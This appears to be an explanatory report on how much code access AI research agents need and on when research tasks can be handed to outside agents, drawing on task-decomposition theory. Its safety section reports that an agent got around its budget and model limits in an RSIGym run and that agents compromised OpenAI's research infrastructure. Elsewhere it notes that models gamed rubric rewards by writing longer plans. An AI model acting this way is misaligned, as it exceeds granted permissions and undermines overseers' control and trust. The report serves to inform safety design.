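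Network access seems to have mattered less. In another data-only run, without access to the public internet, the smaller model solved 21 of 267 terminal attempts, compared with 23 in the run with access and 28 before any changes. The agent traced much of its difficulty to how it had formatted the training data, which a network connection would not have fixed. More money did not reliably help either. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget in four cases, scores rose in three, but two of those gains were less than 3 percentage points, and no run spent its full budget.

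PostTrainBench, an earlier benchmark, gives agents more access and less help. According to Meng and colleagues, an agent gets an H100 chip and an internet connection, but no starting code or training data, and has to build the training system itself. One H100 is still much less computing power than agents can use inside a large laboratory.

An arrangement like RSIGym's might also suit outsourcing. A laboratory could give a key to an outside supplier's agent, which could then request training runs without getting a copy of the laboratory's models. The supplier would still learn something about those models from the results, and the laboratory would have to decide which services the supplier could use.

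### Learning from papers and from other coding tasks

An agent can learn by trial and error without running any code if its attempts are scored in some other way. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model this way to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan. The machine learning papers alone supplied 6,872 goals.

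The model in training saw only the goal and wrote several plans. A frozen copy of the model also saw the requirements, and it checked each plan against them and against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The score was the share of requirements a plan fully met, and GRPO made the higher-scoring plans more likely. In a study that took them 225 hours, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals.

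The method also works in fields where trial and error would be dangerous. In medicine and other sciences, a jury of leading models scored the trained models' plans 12% to 22% higher than the original model's. But nobody carried out the plans, so the study does not show that they would have produced better results. The requirements come from what a paper's researchers did, so they could penalise a plan that solves the problem in a better way. Models can also exploit written criteria. In early experiments, training made the plans much longer, since a longer plan is more likely to mention each requirement, and Goel and colleagues had to limit their length.

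Another option is to train a model to imitate a stronger agent, as Cai and colleagues did. That agent had to run commands in a sandbox to produce the training examples, so the model's supplier can avoid running code only if someone else has already done so.

General coding practice can also replace some research practice. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a single pass through 1,700 expert-built coding tasks raised a model's success rate on all six outside benchmarks. One of these has tasks that take several hours, unlike anything in the training data. Coding tasks are usually quicker to score than research, because a program can check the code without training a new model. However, the benchmarks also test coding, so the study provides little evidence about whether such practice improves a model's choice of experiments.

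### Learning from past experiments

Laboratories keep records of their training runs, which show what happened when someone changed a setting or a piece of code. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, 2026) collected 682 such runs and tested whether language models could predict how they would end. The models saw the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code. Each model received a skill score, defined as 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error of assuming that nothing would change after that point.

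On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely above the 0.62 of a method that only extends the curve. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the curve-extending method scored 0.13. The models' knowledge of training helped most when the early curve gave no information about the outcome. In one test, pairs of runs differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs.

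Models can also learn to forecast runs from records of earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a model of 9 billion parameters on public runs, and it matched the best language model at forecasting loss curves, but not rewards. An agent that could forecast well enough to stop half its runs after the first 20% would use 40% less computing. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail, and those are the most useful ones to stop.

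In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for predictions before a run had started. A world model here predicts the result of an experiment so that nobody has to run it. They gave Claude a description of a training setup and a proposed change, and compared its ranking of changes with the measured results using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

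The average correlation between predicted and actual results over five setups was 0.51 without any records and 0.77 with records of other experiments on the same setup. In a separate test on five pre-training setups, records from other setups raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Better predictions also led to better choices of which experiments to run. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one setup, the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

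Records can mislead if a predictor uses them without understanding the setup. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, an update rule. A simple statistical method looked up similar changes elsewhere, most of which had helped, and predicted an improvement of 0.018. The change made the result worse by 0.036, because the standard recipe in that setup already used Muon. Opus 5 had no records, but it used general knowledge of machine learning to predict that the result would get worse by 0.035, which is almost what running the experiment showed.

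These records come from real experiments, though. The 2,653 in this study took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. An outside supplier with few records of its own would therefore gain less from this method than a large laboratory.

### Training on predicted results

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 machine learning programs and their real output to predict what a program would print, including error messages and its final score. On 1,700 new programs, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. The new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs, so accuracy might be much lower on an unfamiliar task.

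An agent can use these predictions to compare several programs and run only the most promising one. The system also estimates its confidence in each prediction and runs the program when confidence is low. It always runs a program that it predicts will set a new record, because a wrong prediction there would spoil the final result. Agents that used the predictions scored up to 22.1% higher on average than an agent without them, and spent less time running code.

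MLE-World helps an agent while it works on a task. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang and colleagues went further and used predicted results to train the agent. Their agent wrote complete programs for data-science competitions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A second copy of the starting model served as the world model. It read each program and predicted its score, and training used this prediction instead of running the program. The world model had no special training and never changed.

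Predicted scores contain both random errors and consistent biases, and the biases are again the more serious problem. A bias does harm only when its size differs between attempts at the same question, for instance if the world model overrates elaborate programs. If the model overrates all eight attempts by 0.1, the group's average also rises by 0.1 and the update stays the same.

To correct these errors, Yang and colleagues also ran the programs in about 10% of the groups. They used the pairs of real and predicted scores to fit a curve that converts predictions into more realistic scores, and refitted it as training went on. They also gave the real results extra weight in the update:

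g = (ρ × G_real + G_predicted) ÷ (ρ × n_real + n_predicted)

G_real and G_predicted are the summed updates from the real and predicted groups, and n_real and n_predicted are the numbers of those groups. The weight ρ ranges from 1 to 4 and rises as the predictions disagree more with the real results. With one real group and nine predicted ones, the real group has 10% of the total weight when ρ is 1 and 31% when ρ is 4.

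The team trained models of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on 45 competitions, then tested them on 14 others and on 60 tasks from a separate data-science benchmark. The scores below are average percentiles on the competitions' leaderboards. The smaller model's score comes first.

| Training | GPU-hours | New competitions | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 / 9.6 | 17.1 / 23.9 |
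| Real results only | 883 / 1,174 | 15.2 / 18.8 | 25.7 / 31.2 |
| Predicted results only | 269 / 330 | 12.9 / 16.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 |
| Predicted results with about 10% real | 286 / 349 | 16.4 / 21.6 | 28.8 / 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone, without ever running the agent's code, produced 56% to 71% of the improvement that real results produced. Adding real runs took about 6% more computing and raised the scores by another 3.5 to 5.7 points. The combined method used less than a third of the computing of ordinary training in one case and slightly less than that in the other, and its average scores were higher. Without the corrections, mixing real and predicted scores did worse than using real results alone.

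The results may be worse for new research. The competitions and many of their winning solutions are older than the models, so the world model's training data may include descriptions of what works, but it would not include any for a new update rule. The correction is also limited, because the curve can stretch or compress the predicted scores but cannot change their order. If the world model consistently ranks a conventional method above a better unconventional one, the agent can learn of the error only from the few real runs.

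### Why access is a safety question

An agent that can run any program can do whatever its sandbox fails to prevent. If it also has a network connection, a mistake or a deliberate exploit can affect systems outside the experiment. Tight permissions are not always enough. In one RSIGym run, the agent got around the limits on its budget and on the models it could use. A separate monitoring agent detected this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

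In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI had already considered training runs of its most capable models among its riskiest work, because they can combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

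The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions. For more than two weeks, most of the computing for experiments with Astra, the model that concerned OpenAI most, went to testing the new protections. On 7 August, the company found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it further. In the following week, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%.

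That rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs and that total GPU use fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model therefore changed what the researchers worked on much more than how much computing they used. OpenAI's figures do not show whether the substitute experiments were as useful as the ones they replaced.

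OpenAI restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and tighter limits on network access. It also monitors models while they use tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity itself. A supplier that lets agents run any code they write during training would face similar costs, and a small one might struggle to pay for the security staff as well.

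Predicting the results of some attempts instead of running them would reduce the amount of code that needs this protection. If a developer ran only 10% of 12,800 attempts, it would have 1,280 programs to contain. It would still need a secure sandbox, because one harmful program could cause an incident.

### How much freedom an agent needs

There is strong evidence that AI research needs experiments. Predictions can reduce the number of experiments, but the best predictors learn from earlier experiments, and even Yang and colleagues got their best results by running some of the code. Experiments are probably most necessary for new methods, because there are few past results to learn from.

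The claim that training needs trial and error has weaker support. Agents improve by learning from scores on their own attempts, but they can also learn useful research skills by imitation. Those scores can come from written criteria or a world model, so an agent may need much less practice on real experiments than ordinary reinforcement learning would suggest.

An agent meant to invent new methods should be free to write arbitrary code, since a fixed menu of options may exclude the answer. The evidence does not show that it must be able to run everything it writes or have an open network connection. The best test would be to train copies of one model at each level of access, with the same amount of computing, and compare what they discover on new research problems. Until someone does this, a sandbox with a fixed budget, narrow permissions and a small share of real runs looks like a reasonable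 starting point for a supplier.

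## When can a task be split off from the work around it?

An agent with the skill and computing access for a task may still be of little use if handing the task over takes more work than it saves. Theories of when a task can be separated from the work around it come from complex systems research, software design and labour economics.

### Weak links between parts

The social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to do so.

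The heat flow can be described by a table with one entry for each pair of cubicles, giving the rate at which heat passes between them per degree of temperature difference. In Simon's sample table, the entries are 100 for neighbours in the same room, 1 or 2 for neighbours across a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. When heat flows this much faster within rooms than between them, each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

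Simon thought that departments in an organisation resemble the rooms, because most people deal mainly with a few colleagues. If so, a department can work for weeks with only an occasional summary of what the others are doing. Paul Cilliers, a philosopher who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, found this a little optimistic, because the effects of the links between parts are nonlinear and hard to predict. For example, a team that misses a very short message saying that another team has switched from inches to centimetres may have to redo everything.

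Simon also showed how much it helps to be able to finish a part and set it aside. In his example, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the piece he is working on.

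If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes a piece in about nine of every ten (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. His shortcut undercounts the time Hora spends on pieces he finishes, and an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

Checking parts separately can save even more. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial has 100¹⁰ combinations, and a thief who tries them blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, even when the other dials are wrong, the thief can solve them one at a time, in about 500 attempts.

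### Where to divide the work

The same work can be easy or hard to divide depending on where the boundaries go. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes a list of lines, makes a version of each line starting with each of its words, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

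The first design has one module for each step: reading the lines, shifting the words, alphabetising and printing. Another module runs them in sequence. Most programmers would do it this way, but every module depends on how the lines are laid out in memory, so changing the layout means changing every module.

In the second design, one module stores the lines and answers requests such as one for the third character of the second word. No other module depends on how the lines are stored, so changing the storage layout affects only that module. The groups writing the modules can also start work sooner, because they need to agree only on what requests each module accepts and what it returns, not on the detailed table formats they would have to work out together in the first design.

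The two finished programs could be identical when they run. Parnas concluded that it is almost always a mistake to divide a program by the steps of its flowchart. He recommended listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one to a module that hides it from the other modules.

He found that his second design had revealed too much. It fixed the order in which one module listed the shifted lines, which the other modules did not need, and so ruled out some simpler designs. A customer who dictates the method as well as the result can make the same mistake. Hiding decisions can also slow a program down, because modules that cannot read each other's data have to make many more requests. Designers also have to guess which decisions will change, and if they guess wrong, a change may still affect every module.

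### When one weak step spoils the result

Even well-separated parts can depend on one another for their value. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, the chance that the whole product works is the product of the chances that each step succeeds:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed together about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Raising one step to 99% increases the overall success rate to 62%, while raising all ten increases it to 90%. The steps are complements: improving one is worth more when the others are more reliable. Raising a step from 95% to 99% adds 2.5 percentage points if the other nine are at 95%, and 3.7 points if they are at 99%.

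The formula applies when errors stay hidden until the end. If someone can test each step before the next begins, as with the clicking dials, a failure means repeating one step instead of losing the whole product.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, and each task's quality rises from 0 by 0.3 for every hour spent on it, up to a maximum of 1. If the worker spends two hours on each task, each has a quality of 0.6, and the product of the three qualities is 0.216.

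A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.5. The worker has three hours for each of the other two, and their quality rises to 0.9, so output becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.405. Output nearly doubles, although the machine does its task worse than the worker did. If an identical machine takes over a second task, the worker does the last one at a quality of 1, but output falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25. The first machine was worth using at any quality above 0.27, but the second would be worth using only above 0.81.

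Whether a firm should automate one task depends on which others it has already automated. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually. For instance, if a worker's remaining task improves only when they can give it a whole day, automation that frees half a day doesn't improve it. Workers' income can also rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

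This is a problem for forecasts that add up tasks one by one. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, cites a widely quoted 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. Gans and Goldfarb say that if tasks are complements, measures built from such counts overstate how many workers AI will displace. They think forecasters should look instead at which tasks remain bottlenecks and how workers shift their time towards them.

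### Steps that share a check

Some steps are worth handing to an AI system only together with the steps next to them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have an AI system do it and review the output, or let the AI system pass its output to the next step without review. A chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which the person reviews only the last. For example, a data scientist might have the AI system find the data, analyse it and write a report, and then check only the report.

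If t is the time a person needs to request and check one attempt, and the steps succeed independently with chances q₁ to qₖ, the expected human time for a chain of k steps is

t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

Suppose an AI system does three steps, each with a chance p of success, and a human check takes ten minutes and always catches a failure. If a human checks after every step, each step needs 1/p attempts on average, so the checking takes 30/p minutes in total. If a human checks only at the end, a failure at any step means starting again from the first, so the checking takes 10/p³ minutes on average.

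| Chance that each step succeeds | Three separate checks | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 0.58 | 52 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 0.80 | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 0.95 | 32 minutes | 12 minutes |

Chaining takes less time when 10/p³ is less than 30/p, which requires p² to exceed 1/3, so p must exceed about 0.58. Like Hora, the person who checks every step never loses more than one step, but each check takes ten minutes, while Hora's stopping points take him no time.

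The result depends on the final check being quick. If checking the finished work takes 20 minutes instead of 10, p has to exceed 0.82 for chaining to save time. If it takes 30 minutes, as long as the three separate checks together, chaining never saves time. The formula also leaves out the computing that the AI system's attempts use. In a long sequence where each step succeeds 90% of the time, chains of nine or ten steps need the least human time per step, but more than 60% of the attempts at such a chain fail. Shorter chains would be better if each attempt used a lot of computing.

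A chain can also save time when it includes a step that a person would do faster by hand. Suppose the AI system succeeds 95% of the time at the first and third steps and 80% of the time at the second. A person can do the second step in 11 minutes, while checking the AI's work on it as a separate step would take 12.5 minutes (10 ÷ 0.80). But doing that step by hand and checking the other two separately takes about 32 minutes of human time, compared with about 14 minutes for a single chain of all three (10 ÷ (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95)).

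The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their difficulty. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs in which half the steps are easy for AI and half are hard. Suppose each job has ten steps, and each step takes five minutes by hand or one minute to manage an AI attempt. The AI system always succeeds at the easy steps but only one time in ten at the hard ones, so a person should do the hard ones by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 5 × 1 + 5 × 5, or 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, the AI system can do them in one chain that takes one minute to manage, and the job takes 1 + 25, or 26 minutes.

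Better AI can also abruptly change the best way to arrange the work. In another example, AI lowers the cost of a two-step process from 18 to about 12.5 as its success rate on a standard step rises from 25% to 77%. Above 77%, chaining both steps becomes worthwhile and the cost drops quickly towards 2, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier savings would underestimate the later ones.

### Evidence from 872 occupations

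Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on about 18,000 tasks from O\*NET, the American database of jobs. They used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify the tasks people do with AI. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the team had the AI model GPT-5-mini arrange each occupation's tasks into a plausible workflow.

Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other. Runs of such tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, clearly longer than in random shuffles of the task order. The runs were still short, and most consisted of a single task.

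The team also found that, among occupations with similar shares of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for fewer tasks where the suitable ones were more scattered. A rise of 0.1 in the team's measure of scatter, which has a maximum of 1, went with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. This result appeared only when the team counted tasks for which AI needs additional software as suitable, and there was no clear relationship under a stricter definition.

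The third comparison was between similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if people also used AI for the task just before or just after it. The difference shrank to 4–6 points when the team compared tasks within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. In those comparisons, using AI for tasks two places away made almost no difference.

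All three results fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence for it. The data do not show whether anyone ran neighbouring tasks as a chain and checked only the last one. Two neighbouring tasks may suit AI for the same reason, for example because both involve writing. Demirer and colleagues do not claim that the relationships are causal. They found similar patterns when they repeated the analysis with ten other prompts for the workflow, so the results do not seem to depend on one prompt.

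### Weak and strong bundles

The model of Demirer and colleagues also includes the time workers spend handing work to each other. They measure the cost of a job as

(sum of the skills its tasks require) × (working time + hand-off time)

A worker's cost is the total skill their tasks require multiplied by the hours they work. Skill stands for the wage, since more skilled workers cost more per hour. In one example, the first task needs a skill of 2 and takes 4 hours, and the second needs a skill of 4 and takes 2 hours. Splitting the tasks between two specialists adds a 5-hour hand-off to the first worker's time. One worker doing both tasks costs (2 + 4) × (4 + 2), or 36, while two specialists cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2, or 26. If AI reduces both tasks to a skill of 2 and a time of 2 hours, one worker costs 16 and two cost 18. Keeping the tasks together is then cheaper, although the hand-off takes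 as long as before. If AI also made hand-offs faster, splitting the tasks could become worthwhile again.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines the cost of separating tasks that one person now does together. In the model, a job has two tasks. AI can help the worker with one, or do that task alone and leave the other to the worker. In a weak bundle, separating them costs little, so AI takes over one task and the job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the person still does both tasks.

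Suppose a consultant spends four hours interviewing a client's staff and four hours writing recommendations. If an AI system takes notes, the interviews take 2.5 hours, and the total falls from 8 hours to 6.5. The system could instead conduct the interviews alone. The consultant would then spend an hour briefing it and checking the transcripts, four hours writing, and some extra time making up for not having been in the room. Separating the tasks is better only if this extra time is less than 1.5 hours. If it is half an hour, the bundle is weak and the total is 5.5 hours. If it is three hours, the bundle is strong and the total is 8 hours, the same as without AI.

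A summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists three reasons the tasks in a strong bundle can be hard to separate. Workers may need to synchronise their actions, one task may produce knowledge that helps with another, or only the combined result may be measurable. A news report on longform.social adds legal liability, which matters when one person has to answer for all the tasks. The Princeton summary gives radiology as an example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but hospitals are hiring record numbers of them. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

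The strength of a bundle can change. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can rearrange jobs without automating any task if it reduces the context lost when work changes hands. Standard formats for handing work over can also lead to sudden reorganisation of jobs. In the consultant's case, a searchable record of the interviews might cut the extra writing time from three hours to one and turn a strong bundle into a weak one.

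A strong bundle also does not guarantee that a person will keep the job. It makes one task harder to hand over, but an AI system that can do all the tasks could take over the whole bundle. Demirer and colleagues think AI may take over tutoring only once it can do the whole job, because explaining, questioning and diagnosing a student's mistakes follow each other so closely that separate AI tools help less. Strong bundles are therefore a bigger obstacle for narrow specialists than for general agents.

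### A test for separability

These theories suggest four questions to ask before handing over a task:

- Can someone specify what they want without doing most of the work first?
- Can the agent do the task with local knowledge, meaning the instructions and a limited set of materials?
- Can someone check the result for much less effort than doing the task again?
- Can someone fit the result into the rest of the work without changing much else?

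The answers are matters of degree, and they depend partly on how much the recipient already knows about the work.

A historian who has just finished a book can easily hand over the job of making the index. The historian can say which names and subjects to include, the indexer needs only the final pages, a sample of entries will reveal most mistakes, and adding the index doesn't affect the text. Revising the sixth chapter is harder to hand over because the chapter's argument relies on earlier chapters and prepares for later ones, so a good revision may require changes elsewhere.

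Leaving out what the indexer or reviser charges, the time the historian spends on a task handed over is

time to specify + (time to check ÷ chance of success) + time to fit in

Suppose either job would take the historian 20 hours. For the index, specifying the work takes one hour, each check takes two, and adding the finished index to the book takes half an hour. If 80% of attempts succeed, the total is 1 + 2/0.8 + 0.5, or 4 hours. For the chapter, explaining the argument takes five hours, each check takes eight because the historian has to reread the new version against the rest of the book, and the changes to other chapters take five. If 40% of attempts succeed, the total is 5 + 8/0.4 + 5, or 30 hours. The historian should hand over the index and revise the chapter alone, even if the reviser works for free.

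## Does AI research divide into separable tasks?

Some tasks in an AI laboratory are easier to hand over than others. Making a fixed routine run faster on a chip is easy to hand over, but finding out why a large training run has become unstable is much harder, even if an engineer would need a week for either job.

### A chip routine and an unstable run

Suppose the routine normalises the values inside a network. The laboratory can specify the job by supplying a slow version that gives correct answers, the sizes of the inputs, the type of chip and the largest rounding error it will accept. An agent needs little else except the chip's manual. To check the result, an engineer times both versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The new version can replace the old one without changes elsewhere if both store their data in the same format.

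In the other task, the training loss of a large model falls smoothly for three weeks and then jumps. The learning rate may be too high, or the latest batch of text may include a corrupted file. Numbers in one layer may have become too large for the format that stores them, or a chip may be returning wrong results without reporting an error. The laboratory can describe the symptom in a sentence, but it can't say which materials an investigator will need until it knows the cause. The investigator could need the order of the training data, the hardware logs, recent code changes and the records of earlier runs. The most useful clue may be an engineer's memory that a similar jump last spring went away by itself.

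Researchers can test an explanation by returning to a copy of the model saved before the jump, making one change and checking whether the jump happens again. Running this test on 5,000 chips for ten hours costs $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour, while the routine needs a few minutes on one chip. The result can also mislead. A lower learning rate might prevent the jump even if a corrupted file caused it, and the file would then stay in the dataset for the next run. Adding the fix to the training run also takes work, because a lower learning rate changes how fast the model learns and may invalidate the laboratory's forecast of its final performance.

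The table applies the four questions to both tasks, with invented figures. Either job would take the laboratory's own engineer 40 hours.

| | Chip routine | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Time to specify | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Is local knowledge enough? | Yes, the slow version and the manual | No, the cause could be anywhere in the project |
| Time to check one attempt | 0.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 25% | 50% |
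| Time to fit in | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Total time for the engineer | 6 hours | 42 hours |

The routine is worth handing over even though the agent fails three times out of four, because any success rate above 1.4%, or 0.5 ÷ (40 − 4), would be enough. The unstable run would be worth handing over only if the agent succeeded more than 55% of the time, or 12 ÷ (40 − 18).

A low success rate therefore does not show that a task is inseparable. Udinmwen reports that in November, OpenAI's agents failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If a laboratory can test such code with little effort, it can tolerate many failed attempts.

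The investigation also includes smaller jobs that are easy to hand over. One agent could search the hardware logs for errors while another reads the text the model processed just before the jump. An engineer would still have to choose which explanations to pursue and work out what the findings mean together. People who disagree about whether AI research is separable mostly disagree about how much of the work requires this kind of judgment.

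### The case for dividing research

Drexler argues that complex work always involves a division of knowledge and labour, whoever does it. Organisations divide tasks among people and so already do things that no individual could. Someone has to coordinate the specialists, but he thinks the coordinator needs only a limited part of what each of them knows. The manager of a chemical plant project has to know what the chemists need and when they will finish, but can leave the reactions to them.

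His main example is a service that designs engineering systems. One component discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the discussion into a technical specification. A third proposes, simulates and scores designs, and a library stores the results for later projects. Human engineers organise design in much the same way. In the sample project, the corresponding steps would be choosing to work on training speed, fixing the target loss, testing update rules and recording which ones failed.

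This is good evidence that research can be divided, but weaker evidence that an outsider could do one of the parts. The chemists and accountants of one company share managers who can settle misunderstandings quickly. In Drexler's design service, the client and the system refine the objectives as they work, so a firm that supplied only one component would have to keep up with a changing specification.

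AI research is in some ways easier to divide into separate tasks than research in other fields, because much of it takes place in shared codebases, with standard benchmarks and numerical scores. In the nanoGPT contest, strangers improve one another's work because they all start from the same script and aim for the same loss on the same machine. A contributor does not need to know why earlier contributors made their changes. However, this works because someone has already chosen the question and the measure of success. The contest is no help to a researcher deciding what a new benchmark should measure.

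*Building AI Research Fleets* (Goldhaber and Hoogland, 2025) proposes organising research around many specialised agents, each with its own niche, such as reviewing the literature, generating hypotheses or running experiments. The agents leading a project would report to a human researcher and ask for guidance when they needed it. Thousands of agents might test slight variations of one idea, and nearly all the variations would fail. Goldhaber and Hoogland compare this specialisation to the industrial revolution, when factories divided a craftsman's work into repeatable tasks instead of building mechanical craftsmen.

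The factory comparison fits testing variants well, but it fits less well when the result of one experiment changes what the next should be, because a factory's managers choose the product before they set up the line. One reader of the proposal also objected that a fleet of agents is only one possible design, and that much automation consists of ordinary tools and scripts.

### Holding the whole idea in mind

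Ngo used his own essay on Drexler's report, *Comments on CAIS*, as a counterexample. For most of the time he was writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. He had formed that impression through conversations and reading, it drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services could share the task of understanding such an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote the essay.

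A researcher's choice of the next experiment may likewise depend on a half-formed view of why the last five failed, which a list of their results would not convey. New concepts are an extreme case. Nobody could have written a specification for information entropy before Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948, but afterwards other people could work separately on the problems it defined.

Drexler's best reply is that a service can have a narrow task and broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, may translate better if it knows a lot about the world. By the same reasoning, one service could read everything Ngo had read and write the whole essay. But this answers the objection by making the service larger, which leaves less room for narrow specialists.

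Ngo objects to dividing an intelligent system along boundaries that people must specify, or at least understand, because he expects training to find better ones. He does not deny that such a system may have parts. His objection matters for outsourcing even if Drexler is right that every capable system divides its work internally, because a buyer and a seller need a boundary they can describe in a contract. They cannot trade one part of a network if neither of them understands what that part does.

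### Problems with a solution somewhere else

In an online discussion of dividing up AI work, one contributor described a former job inventing new devices, which included sketching algorithms, reading the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and finding out what users needed. The contributor was not the best person at each of these tasks, but a problem with the laser was sometimes best solved by changing the algorithm, and a problem with the chip sometimes disappeared when the team realised it had slightly misunderstood what users needed.

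With separate suppliers, the team might never find such solutions. Suppose the laser is too noisy and a better one costs $50,000, but two days of work on the algorithm, costing $2,000, would make the noise harmless. A laser company contracted to reduce the noise will fulfill its contract by supplying the better laser.

Large training runs have similar problems. One improvement may require the network to store its internal values in a particular format, while another saves time by storing them in a different format that suits the chip. Each works when a team tests it alone, but to combine them someone has to find a way to reconcile the formats, which takes knowledge of the method and the hardware. Otherwise, one has to be dropped. A leading laboratory's training system contains many such dependencies, so an outside improvement may be hard to adopt even if it is easy to test.

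The coordinator that Drexler describes could catch some of these cases. It could ask the laser specialist what resources it would take to reduce the noise and the algorithm specialist what it would take to tolerate it, then compare the two estimates without knowing how to do either job. But someone has to think of asking the algorithm specialist. Ngo expects that a service that combines other services on unfamiliar tasks would itself need a broad understanding of the world. This seems right for new problems, though a list of past solutions might be enough for familiar ones.

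### Unwritten knowledge and "dark matter"

An agent cannot read what a team knows but has not written down. For example, an engineer may know that a benchmark is unreliable for small models, or that a colleague abandoned an idea because of a deadline rather than because it failed. A new team member learns such things by talking to colleagues.

Agents can infer some of this. A mathematician who commented on the research fleet proposal regularly gave an AI model a draft paper at the end of the day and asked how to extend the work. The answers were usually useless. But once, in November 2024, the model described the long-term vision that had motivated the paper, although the draft contained only some of the vision's technical foundations. The mathematician doubted that any of the graduate students on the project had seen the vision as clearly.

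This is one anecdote, and the commenter thought the model couldn't carry out the vision. It also concerns knowledge that a model can sometimes infer from a text, such as where a draft's argument is heading. A model can't learn from a draft that a training run behaved strangely last spring.

People can also write down more of how they do their work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 26.6% of OpenAI Codex users use "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. The figure covers all kinds of work, not just AI research, and instructions are easier to write for a routine procedure than for a judgement.

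The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that a list of the tasks in a large research project leaves out a lot of "dark matter" that fits no category. Noticing that two teams use the same word for different measurements might be an example. Such work is hard to hand over because nobody knows in advance that it will be necessary. Paleka considers taste and the ability to come up with ideas even bigger obstacles. These abilities are hard to train because the evidence that an idea was good may arrive long after someone proposed it.

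Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes a similar point with an analogy in *Foom & Doom 1*. If people were like the AI systems of the time, they could do narrow parts of founding and running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign the tasks and keep the larger project on track. Senior researchers do this work in a laboratory.

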